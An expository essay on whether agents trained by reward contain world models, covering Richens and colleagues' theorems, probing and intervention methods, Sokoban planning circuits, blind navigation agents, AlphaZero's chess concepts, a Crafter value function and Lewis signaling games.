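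The failure rate $\delta$ is defined relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability $q$, this agent must achieve it with probability at least $(1-\delta)q$. For example, if $\delta = 0.1$ and the best possible agent achieves a goal 60 per cent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 54 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth $n$, although the proof uses only a small set of them.

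Let $P$ be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the policy with different goals can compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ whose error is limited by

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.24 if the agent can handle goals of depth 11, and at most about 0.075 at depth 101. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$ may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but the same limit of about 0.075 applies if it can handle goals of depth 901.

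For rare events, the error limit can exceed the probability itself. If $P = 0.01$, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ has an error limit of about 0.015 at depth 101, so it could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. When an outcome is certain, as when "use" opens a locked door for an agent with the key, $P(1-P)$ is zero and the estimate must be exact.

The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the probabilities of moving between them are fixed, and that the agent observes the full state. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out a maze whose door can't be locked again once it is unlocked, unless the game restarts. The agent also must not choose its actions at random.

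### Reading the odds from a choice

Suppose that "move forward" on a slippery square works with an unknown probability $P$, and a tester wants to find $P$ by querying the policy. The tester gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- take action A now, then try the move ten times and succeed at most $k$ times;
- take action B now, then try the move ten times and succeed more than $k$ times.

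The agent can't affect how often the move works, so it can only bet on one of the alternatives, and its first action shows which one.

If $P$ is 0.7 and $k$ is 6, the chance of more than six successes in ten attempts is about 0.65, so a perfect agent takes B. If $k$ is 7, the chance of more than seven successes is about 0.38, so the agent takes A. The tester raises $k$ from 0 and notes where the agent switches from B to A. Dividing that value, 7, by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7 for $P$.

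Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for making the move from the right square and one for where it leads. Counting the first action, ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. More attempts allow a finer estimate, so the error limit shrinks as depth increases.

An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but with $\delta = 0.5$ it can take the worse bet only if that bet is at least half as likely to win as the better one. In this example it could switch as early as $k = 6$ or as late as $k = 8$, so the estimate would lie between 0.6 and 0.8.

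The procedure examines only the agent's choices, so it works even when nobody can inspect the network. It also avoids a problem with probes, which are themselves trained and may supply some of the structure that researchers then attribute to the network. The agent may receive its goals as unlabelled numbers, but the tester must know which numbers stand for which goal to infer any odds from the agent's choices.

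Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action in a given state could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on records of random behaviour 500 to 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length.

All the agents violated the theorem's central assumption, because they failed completely at some goals however much they were trained and however deep the goals were. That makes the worst-case $\delta$ equal to 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. The procedure still worked, and its average error fell from 0.171, with the least training and goals of depth 10, to 0.031, with the most training and goals of depth 200 or more. In this environment, a low average failure rate on long goals was enough for the procedure to work.

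However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each one learned an explicit model from its records and used it to choose actions. The recovery procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment fairly tests whether the procedure can find information the agents are known to have. It provides no evidence that a model-free network trained by reward acquires that information, so the argument relies on the proof for that claim.

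### Information that nothing may use

The proof shows that the policy contains the information. Richens and colleagues state that the proof doesn't show that the agent uses this information for planning, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

A table that lists a good action for every history and every goal would count as a competent agent. It would also contain a world model in the sense used here, because a tester could recover the transition probabilities from it. But choosing an action would only require looking up an entry, without predicting anything or using a separate record of those probabilities.

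The result is still much stronger than the good regulator theorem. Nobody can learn anything about the weather from the cold store's policy of running at full power, but a table with the same action in every entry would fail at many of the goals that Richens and colleagues require. A table that succeeds at them must fit the environment closely enough that someone could reconstruct the environment from it.

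The theorem also leaves little room for the agent to be wrong about its environment. The procedure recovers the environment's real probabilities because a competent agent's choices have to follow them, and an agent that was badly wrong about them would not be competent. Richens and colleagues suggest a variant for mistaken agents, which assumes that the agent has a model, which may be false, and acts nearly optimally according to it. The same procedure then recovers the agent's own model, including its mistakes. This version is closer to philosophers' idea of content, since a state with content can be mistaken. But it assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

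### Agents that need no world model

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with immediate outcomes doesn't need a world model. Suppose such an agent must reach a certain state in one step and can take action 1 or action 2. It only has to pick the action that is more likely to work, so it would take action 1 whether the chances were 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.2.

The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. All choices are then equally good, so any set of choices is optimal, whatever the probability $P$ of reaching a given state. Therefore, no procedure could narrow down $P$ from the choices of an agent that is perfect at immediate goals.

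The vehicle is rewarded immediately, so it only needs to prefer one turn over the other. The Key Minigrid agent is harder to classify. It needs several steps to earn its reward, but it has only one goal and no input for receiving another. A tester can't offer it a choice between two goals, so the theorem doesn't apply. It may have learned what keys do to doors, or only a habit like that of Suau's Q-value agents.

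Agents the theorem doesn't cover may still have world models. For example, a network trained with one fixed reward on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban appears to plan ahead, although the evidence comes from its activations. But a network can also perform well on average without a coherent world model. Some networks that usually give good directions have learned an incoherent map of the streets.

### Random choices and hidden states

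Two of the theorem's assumptions exclude many real agents. Policies trained with the rule from the previous section sample their actions from a probability distribution, and the Key Minigrid agent sees only the squares in front of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though with some drawbacks.

When an agent chooses at random, the tester checks whether it is more likely to choose A or B. This works only if $\delta$ is below 0.5. An agent that tossed a coin between A and B would succeed half the time, because their chances of success add up to 1. Its success rate would therefore always be at least half the best possible, even though its choices would contain no information about $P$.

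For $N$ attempts, which correspond to a goal depth of $2N+1$, Cifuentes's limit on the error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

With $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and a depth of 101, this comes to about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that doesn't randomise. Cifuentes compares this to computing, where a randomised method can often solve a problem with less insight into it than a deterministic method requires.

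The same limit holds when the agent can't observe the full state, even if every state looks the same to it. After its first action, the agent can move at random. Because there is no deadline, it will eventually reach the slippery square and try the move as often as the goal requires. Only the first decision takes any knowledge, because the agent has to bet on the likelier alternative.

This makes the extension weaker than it sounds. The goals refer to the environment's real states, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an agent that always observed the same thing could perform perfectly without any information about $P$. Cifuentes also notes that the result might fail if agents had to reach their goals quickly. Most tasks that people care about have a deadline, which would make random wandering a poor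 strategy.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. In the original proof, a goal such as "at most six successes in ten attempts" covers hundreds of sequences of successes and failures, and the agent must handle all of them as alternatives. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as one success or a run of failures. If $P$ is 0.2, a perfect agent prefers seven failures in a row (a chance of about 0.21) to one success, but prefers one success to eight failures in a row (about 0.17). These two choices place $P$ between about 0.19 and 0.20. We can therefore infer the odds from an agent's choices even if it isn't competent at very complicated goals.

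### When the environment changes

An agent may also have to pursue one goal in many altered versions of its environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that performs well under a sufficiently large set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. This model specifies which variables influence which, and by how much, so the agent can use it to predict the effects of changing one of them.

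Their example is a doctor who moves to a new ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. Suppose fever and infection nearly always occurred together on the old ward, but the treatment lowers fever without curing the infection. A doctor who had learned only that the two go together would send infected patients home. To avoid this, the doctor needs to know that infection causes fever and that the treatment acts only on the fever.

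Richens and Everitt's proof also relies on the point at which a choice switches. They consider mixtures of changes to the environment and find the proportions at which the agent's best decision changes. These proportions determine the causal structure and the probabilities. The recovered model is exact if the agent's decisions are perfect. If they fall slightly short, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be impossible to recover.

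This kind of robustness requires more information than success at many goals. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables, X and Y, that change within the same step. Nearly any set of transition probabilities is consistent both with X causing Y and with Y causing X. An agent can pursue any goal using these probabilities alone, but if someone takes control of one variable, the agent also needs to know which one causes the other.

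The causal theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment before the agent is scored, such as a diagnosis or a prediction. It doesn't cover Key Minigrid, where the agent's actions change what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the proof to such tasks, since the restriction mainly simplifies it. The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, and an agent that handles fewer changes may have only part of the causal model.

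The paper connects its result to the hypothesis that reward is enough. Agents rewarded for success across many environments have to learn a causal model to keep succeeding, and the same model would let them pursue other goals in those environments. That could explain how a narrow reward produces broad abilities. But training can't always provide the model an agent needs. If the agent's experience fits two causal models equally well, as the old ward's records may fit both "infection causes fever" and "fever causes infection", it can't use reward to determine which one is right.

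## What researchers find inside networks trained by reward

The theorem about goal-conditioned agents shows that information can be recovered from an agent's choices, but not whether anything inside the agent uses it. To find out, researchers have to examine the agent's activations. The most thorough work of this kind is on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and it provides good evidence that an agent trained only by reward can form a plan, revise it and then carry it out.

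### Reading a feature, then changing it

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network's activity indicates which way a box is about to go. They record the activations while the agent plays, mark each record with what happened next, and train a linear probe on these examples. For each possible answer $k$, the probe has a list of weights $w_k$, and it computes a score from the activations $g$:

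$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

For each label, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. If the activations are (2, 1, 0) and the weights are (1, 0, −1) for "left" and (0, 1, 1) for "right", the scores are 2 and 1, so the probe outputs "left". The researchers supply the words "left" and "right", and training the probe doesn't change the network.

A feature that a probe finds in a network's activations may already have been in the input, as with the key number in Key Minigrid. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw input and measure how much more accurate the probe on the activations is.

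The next step is an intervention that adds the probe's weights to the activity:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

Adding the weights for "right" to the example gives (2, 2, 1). The score for "right" rises from 1 to 3 and the score for "left" falls from 2 to 1, so the probe now predicts "right". Adding $w_k$ always raises the score for $k$ by the sum of its squared weights, so only the agent's behaviour can show whether the network uses this activity. If the box now goes right, the activity that the probe reads influences the agent's actions. If it still goes left, the network may not use that activity, or the change may have been too small.

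Researchers have applied the same pair of methods to networks trained by prediction, including Othello-GPT, which learned from records of board-game moves.

### When the probe does the work

A probe is a trained classifier, so it might compute a feature instead of finding it in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. For example, a probe that could solve Sokoban by itself would output the solution even if the activations were only a copy of the board.

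Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to measure this danger. They studied ELMo, a language model, using probes that assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. They created the control task by giving every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random. If "dog" drew tag 17, the correct answer for "dog" was 17 in every sentence. A probe can learn these random tags only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

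| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost anything, so its success is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. This is a reason to prefer small linear probes.

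*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind selectivity, that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. It tested a different kind of probe, which reached 74.48 per cent on random tags even though other tests had suggested that it learned little by itself. If the activations make each word easy to identify, as Hewitt and Liang suspected of ELMo's first layer, they account for some of that success. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, still presents control tasks as a baseline, and takes low selectivity to mean that we can't tell what the probe has exploited.

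Even a perfectly selective probe cannot show that a network uses the information the probe detects, because a network can carry information that it never uses. Only an intervention can show that the information affects the output.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Sokoban in which the player moves around an 8×8 grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

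Their agent is model-free and uses a design that Arthur Guez and co-workers introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and carries them over from one move to the next. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The designers supplied a memory laid out like the board but didn't specify what the 32 numbers should represent.

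Agents of this design already behaved as if they planned. They solved more puzzles when they had to wait before moving, and they did better at Sokoban than MuZero, an agent that learns an explicit model and searches through it. But a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The agent must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does.

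They trained probes for two features of each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto the square later in the game and, if so, from which direction it will next do so.
- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction the next box will go.

Each feature has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The board doesn't show the correct value, which researchers can determine only by letting the agent finish the game. The probe therefore has to predict the agent's future behaviour from its current activity.

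Each probe used only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. With five possible answers, it had 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle itself. The baseline probe received the seven input numbers that describe the same square.

Most squares have the value "never", so a probe could score high on simple accuracy without detecting anything. If 90 per cent of squares had that value, a probe that always output "never" would be right 90 per cent of the time. Bush and colleagues instead used the macro F1 score, which scores the probe on each of the five values separately and averages the results. The probe that always output "never" would score only about 0.19 out of 1.

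The probes on the agent's activity did far better than the baseline for both features. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the probes' input, as Bush and colleagues did next, improved the baseline considerably but made little difference to the probes on the agent's activity. The agent's activity at a single square therefore indicated what would happen there, even though that depends on walls, boxes and targets elsewhere on the board.

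When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing. From tick to tick, several paths grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some games, a short path that wouldn't have worked was replaced by a longer one that would. In others, the paths from two boxes swapped targets.

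These were selected examples, so Bush and colleagues also measured the process over 1,000 games. They made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose over those ticks, which Bush and colleagues take to mean that the plans improved. The score measures how well the arrows match what the agent later does, so it would also rise if the agent were only settling on a decision, good or bad. But the agent also solved more puzzles when it was made to wait. Over the first 50 million steps of training, this benefit appeared together with readable plans.

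### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Without intervention, it took the short path. They added the probe's "never" weights to the agent's activity at squares on the short path, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long path. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long path. In a second set of levels, they used the same method to try to make the agent push a box along a longer path.

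For comparison, they added random directions of similar size. The success rates were as follows.

| Layer | Agent's route, probe direction | Agent's route, random direction | Box's route, probe direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short path can make the agent leave it. Their effect also varied widely, with a standard deviation above 30 points for the agent's route at every layer. The probe directions outperformed random ones most clearly for the box's route at layer 3, where they succeeded about 20 times as often.

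The interventions made the agent do something worse than it would have done by itself, so they can't have worked simply by helping it play. They also marked a direction on only the first square of the long route. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan read from the network afterwards followed the new route, so the network must have filled in the rest.

The 200 levels of each kind were rotated and mirrored versions of 25 handmade ones, so the sample is less varied than 200 separately designed levels would be. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different design and in an agent for a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

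### How the plan takes shape

A probe can find a plan without showing how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied an agent of the same design, trained on 10×10 boards, and found that they didn't need probes. Each of the agent's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation per square. Many channels correspond to a direction of movement. If one of the "push right" channels is active at a square, a box on that square will move right at some point. Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels. They inspected all 96 channels, identified 59 as path channels and found no pattern in 21 of the others.

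The weights between the channels extend the plan. In a row of five squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5, the box activates "push right" at square 1. The target activates it at square 4, because a box has to move right from there to reach the target. One set of weights passes the activation one square to the right, and another passes it one square to the left. After one round, squares 1 to 4 are active and the route is complete. Other weights link the channels for different directions, so a route can turn a corner.

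If a wall blocks the way, the network produces a negative value there. The same weights pass this value back along the route, so the route fades and another replaces it. When two routes from a box are equally good, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels in one such level, and both routes remained active.

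These weights encode the effects of actions, such as a push to the right moving a box one square to the right. The negative values keep the plan from running through walls. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this information as part of a transition model, and it meets the predictive definition of a world model for that part of the game. The finding goes further than the theorem on goal-conditioned agents because here the network uses the information to choose its moves.

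They tested their account by setting to zero the values that channels had carried over from the previous step. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Doing it to only 37 path channels, chosen at random to match the size of the other group, still cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

Taufeeque and colleagues then changed the channels to try to change the agent's next action. Changing the box channels worked in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for a probe that predicted box movements. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that a probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict, including channels that merely correlate with the ones that drive behaviour. A direction found by a probe therefore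 only approximates what the network uses.

One result from Taufeeque and colleagues should make observers careful about describing an agent's preferences. The agent's path channels don't encode the length of a route, even though the agent lost 0.1 points per step in training and usually takes short routes. It takes short routes because their two ends meet before a longer route has connected. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

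The researchers also strengthened the plan-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, after which the agent could solve a 40×40 level. That result would be hard to predict from a mistaken account of the mechanism. They examined one trained network in detail and found the same main elements in four others.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their agent is a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety research for a learned system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. The experiments establish that the agent extends and prunes routes on a grid, and the description fits if that counts as reasoning.

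### Maps in the memory of blind agents

The Sokoban agent's memory has a place for every square, which may make a spatial plan easier to learn. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent whose memory is instead a plain list of numbers with no spatial arrangement. The agent receives only the position of its goal and its own position and heading, so it has no vision, touch or hearing. It has to cross a simulated copy of a real house that it has never visited. At each step it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. Training rewards it for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

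The agents reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of attempts, and their routes were 62.9 per cent as efficient as the shortest ones. A simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets was only 46 per cent as efficient, even when Wijmans and colleagues told it the better way round each wall. Agents without memory almost never succeeded, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

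A linear probe of the agent's memory identified whether the last action had led to a collision with 98 per cent accuracy. Using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers, the accuracy was still 96 per cent. The agent has no collision sensor and nobody trained the network to detect collisions, but they are easy to infer when an attempt to move forward hardly changes the agent's position.

In their main experiment, Wijmans and colleagues let an agent travel from a starting point to a goal, then copied its final memory into a second agent at the same starting point. The second agent, trained to use such memories, followed routes that were 85.0 per cent as efficient as the shortest ones, taking shortcuts past the first agent's detours.

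The jump from 62.9 to 85.0 overstates the memory's contribution. Wijmans and colleagues also trained second agents that started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network led along the same path. Agents given the first agent's memory beat both groups by 13 points, which is still a large difference. The comparison with the untrained network shows that this difference came from the first agent's training.

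The transplant helped just as much when the second agent had to travel from the goal back to the start. A stored list of moves would have been of little use for that, which is why Wijmans and colleagues describe the memory as a map. This record of the surroundings could support predictions about where a step forward would be blocked, but the transplant doesn't show that the agent makes them.

They also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the memory. The drawn and true plans overlapped on an average of 32.5 per cent of the area that either plan covered, against 12.5 per cent for an untrained agent's memory. Hewitt and Liang's objection applies to part of this result, because the drawing network had itself learned what houses look like. When an agent had walked along one wall, the drawing network often added a parallel wall to make a corridor.

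Two other results show how much the map depends on the task. Agents trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the best paths there and failed every time in a new house. When Wijmans and colleagues gave agents a depth camera, they found no convincing evidence of a map in the agents' memory. They suspect that agents with vision can solve the task in simpler ways.

### Human concepts in a chess network

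In Sokoban and navigation, researchers looked for features that any competent player would need. In chess, they can ask whether a network arrives at concepts that people developed over centuries. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examined the chess version of AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, without any human games.

The researchers took many of their concepts from conventional chess programs, which contain formulas for concepts such as king safety, piece mobility and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). A computer can use these formulas to calculate the correct value of each concept in any position. The researchers trained a linear probe for each concept at many depths in the network and many stages of its training. Once the network was trained, the probes could predict many of the concepts more accurately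 from its activity than from its input. The predictions were usually incomplete, so the network's features only partly match the human concepts.

Many concepts became readable in AlphaZero's network at about the same early point in training, when its choice of moves was also changing quickly. The published version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* suggests that this was a critical period for acquiring knowledge. At first, the pieces on each side largely accounted for the network's evaluation of a position, and mobility and king safety became important only later. A second training run developed very similarly.

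McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation. One can calculate the king's safety from AlphaZero's activity, but that doesn't show that AlphaZero uses this information to choose a move. This is much weaker evidence than the Sokoban interventions provide, although chess is a far richer game.

AlphaZero also had more help than the Sokoban agent, because it was given the rules of the game and a search procedure. The probes examined only the network, so the concepts they found weren't simply part of the search program. But the network had learned from games in which the search helped choose the moves. AlphaZero is therefore evidence about learning without human examples, but not about learning without a model of the game.

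A network can play well without using human concepts at every stage of its computation. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength.

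In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity without deciding in advance what to look for, because a search for human concepts would miss any others. They selected the concepts that were both new and teachable, had four grandmasters study them, and measured what the players learned. They report that the knowledge passed from the network to the players.

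This is an unusual case of people learning from numbers that nobody had labelled. Four players are too few to show how well others would learn, and these four were among the people best equipped to understand an unfamiliar chess idea. Their success shows that AlphaZero's activity contains patterns that people can use, but the players and the network may not have the same concept, since a grandmaster's reasons for thinking a move is good may play no part in the network's calculation.

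### Testing a value function by changing the game

Researchers can also change the input instead of the activations. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, using Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent collects materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. It earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, gains 0.1 for each unit of health it recovers, and loses 0.1 for each unit it loses.

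Naderi and colleagues tested the agent's value function on 3,483 situations in which the agent was about to collect its first diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. They made four versions of each situation: with both the diamond and the pickaxe, with only the diamond, with only the pickaxe, and with neither. The value function's estimate was highest for the version with both in 95.6 per cent of the situations, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random estimates. In the same test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.7 per cent.

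Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function has learned the rule about diamonds. That conclusion requires evidence that a pickaxe adds more value when a diamond is present. A function that simply added 0.5 for any diamond and 0.2 for any pickaxe would also give the version with both the highest value of the four, 0.7, without connecting pickaxes with diamonds.

Another finding by Naderi and colleagues makes the simple sum less likely. The value function generally gives a lower estimate when the inventory is fuller, because a fuller inventory means that the agent has already collected most of the available rewards. When they swapped the inventories of early and late situations, the late inventory lowered the estimate in both situations in 89.1 per cent of pairs. If a pickaxe by itself lowers the estimate, the version with both pickaxe and diamond can have the highest estimate only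 if the diamond changes the pickaxe's effect on it.

Their test with water is better designed, because a value function that added a fixed amount for water would fail it. They compared how much the sight of water raised the estimate when the agent was healthy or weak, and thirsty or not. In 82.3 per cent of situations, water added most when the agent was both weak and thirsty. The result for food was similar, at 83.2 per cent.

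The paper's title claims a world model, which is more than the tests establish, because a value function doesn't have to predict what an action will do. The value function helps train the policy, which chooses the actions and may have learned something different. All the tests concern a single training run, and the diamond test used only situations from successful games.

The same study shows how easily people can describe these numbers in the language of feelings. In 69 per cent of games, the agent died by walking into lava, and Naderi and colleagues call situations with negative estimates "depressed states". The scoring explains the behaviour more simply. Once the agent has collected nearly everything, it can expect to lose health, and lava ends the game without a penalty. When they subtracted 2 points for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava.

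### What each design can establish

The researchers changed different things in these experiments, so the results can support different conclusions, although the experiments are often cited together as evidence that reward produces internal models.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they compared it with | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Activity at chosen squares | Random directions | The plan influences the route |
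| Taufeeque and colleagues | Single channels and the weights between them | Other channels and earlier probes | A mechanism that builds the plan |
| Wijmans and colleagues | The memory with which a second agent starts | Empty and untrained memories | The memory contains usable spatial information |
| McGrath and colleagues | Nothing | The network's input | Human concepts are readable from the activity |
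| Naderi and colleagues | The game situation | An expected order of values | The estimates respond to combinations of circumstances |

Changing the input has an advantage over changing the activity because the agent receives an ordinary game situation, whereas an intervention can push a network into a state that would never occur in play. But an input test examines only the network's inputs and outputs, so it can't show which part of the activity carries the information.

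Researchers would have to combine the two approaches to settle whether the Q-value agents in Suau's corridor had a false "I hold the key" state or only a habit. Changing the input can show that the key number hardly matters at position 6, but that fits both explanations. Researchers could instead train a probe for holding the key, check whether it gives a positive result at position 6 when the agent has no key, and then subtract the probe's direction from the network's activations to see whether the agent turns back.

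Whether this worked would depend on the probe's training examples. On its usual route, the agent nearly always holds the key from position 3 onwards, so a probe trained only on that route could learn to detect the agent's position and still appear to detect the key. Researchers would need runs that include every position both with and without the key before they could count a "yes" from the probe as a mistake about the key.

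## How signals and words acquire a use through reward

The outputs described so far move something in the world. Even after someone crossed the vehicle's wires, the motors still determined which output led to the food. An output can also be a signal that affects only another agent. If that agent is still learning how to respond, no use of the signal is right or wrong until the two agents settle on a use. Words are similar, since English speakers could have used any other sound for a key.

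### A code from four urns

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game in which a sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one act that fits it, and both players gain if the receiver chooses that act. The signals have no meaning beforehand. Lewis used the game to analyse conventional meaning, as Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues explain in *Some dynamics of signaling games*.

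Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, studied what happens when the players start at random and learn only from success. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, analyse the smallest version, with two equally likely states (1 and 2), two signals (A and B) and two acts (1 and 2). The sender has an urn for each state, with balls marked A or B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls marked 1 or 2. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on it. Each player then returns the ball to its urn and, only after a success, adds another of the same kind.

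Suppose the first round succeeds with state 1, signal A and act 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now holds two A balls and one B ball, and the receiver's urn for signal A holds two balls for act 1 and one for act 2. When state 1 next occurs, the players can succeed through A or through B, and their total chance is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{11}{18}\approx 0.61$$

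In state 2, the chance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{5}{12}\approx 0.42$$

Both chances were 0.50 before the success, and their average is now only about 0.51. The players do worse in state 2 because the receiver now tends to respond to A with act 1, whatever the state. But this also makes B more likely than A to succeed in state 2. A now succeeds there one time in three and B one time in two, so if the urns haven't changed in the meantime, the next success in state 2 has a 60 per cent chance of coming through B. A success with B would add a B ball to the sender's urn for state 2 and an act 2 ball to the receiver's urn for B.

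Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, follows Skyrms in measuring what a signal $m$ conveys about a state $s$ by how much it changes the state's probability:

$$\log_2\frac{P(s\mid m)}{P(s)}$$

At the start, A carries no information about state 1. After the first success, A raises the probability of state 1 from 1/2 to 4/7, or about 0.19 bits of information. In a finished code, it raises the probability to 1, which is one bit. Skyrms described this information as created out of nothing. The designer supplied the states, the acts and the rule for which act fits which state, but not the link between signals and states.

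Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the share of successful rounds approaches 1. In half of all runs, A becomes paired with state 1 and B with state 2, and in the other half the code is reversed. This was not obvious in advance, because the players could have got stuck "babbling", where the sender ignores the state, the receiver ignores the signal, and neither can do better by changing alone.

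The proof relies on the quantity

$$Q = x_{1A}\,x_{2B}-x_{1B}\,x_{2A}$$

where $x_{1A}$ is the share of all the sender's balls that are A balls in the urn for state 1, and so on. If the sender uses A equally often in both states, $Q$ is zero and the signals convey nothing. After the success in the example, $Q$ is 2/5 × 1/5 − 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.04. Argiento and colleagues show that $Q$ tends to move further from zero whenever it is positive or negative, until the code is complete. An accidental link between a state and a signal therefore tends to strengthen itself, and neither player needs to know that there is another player.

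### Codes that stop short

The guarantee fails if one state is more common than the other. If state 1 occurs nine times in ten, a receiver that always chooses act 1 succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and both signals can become established for state 1. Barrett and Zollman (2008) point out in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* that this habit then persists because the urns have no penalty for failure.

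With more than two states, the players can get stuck even if all states are equally likely. Barrett and Zollman describe a case with three states and three signals. The sender uses signal 1 in both state 1 and state 2, and chooses at random between signals 2 and 3 in state 3. The receiver responds to signal 1 by choosing at random between acts 1 and 2, and to the other signals with act 3. The players always succeed in state 3 and half the time in the other two, so they succeed two times in three overall. Game theorists call this arrangement partial pooling, because one signal covers several states. If the sender alone switched to a separate signal for each state, the receiver would still respond to signal 2 with act 3, and the success rate would fall to one half.

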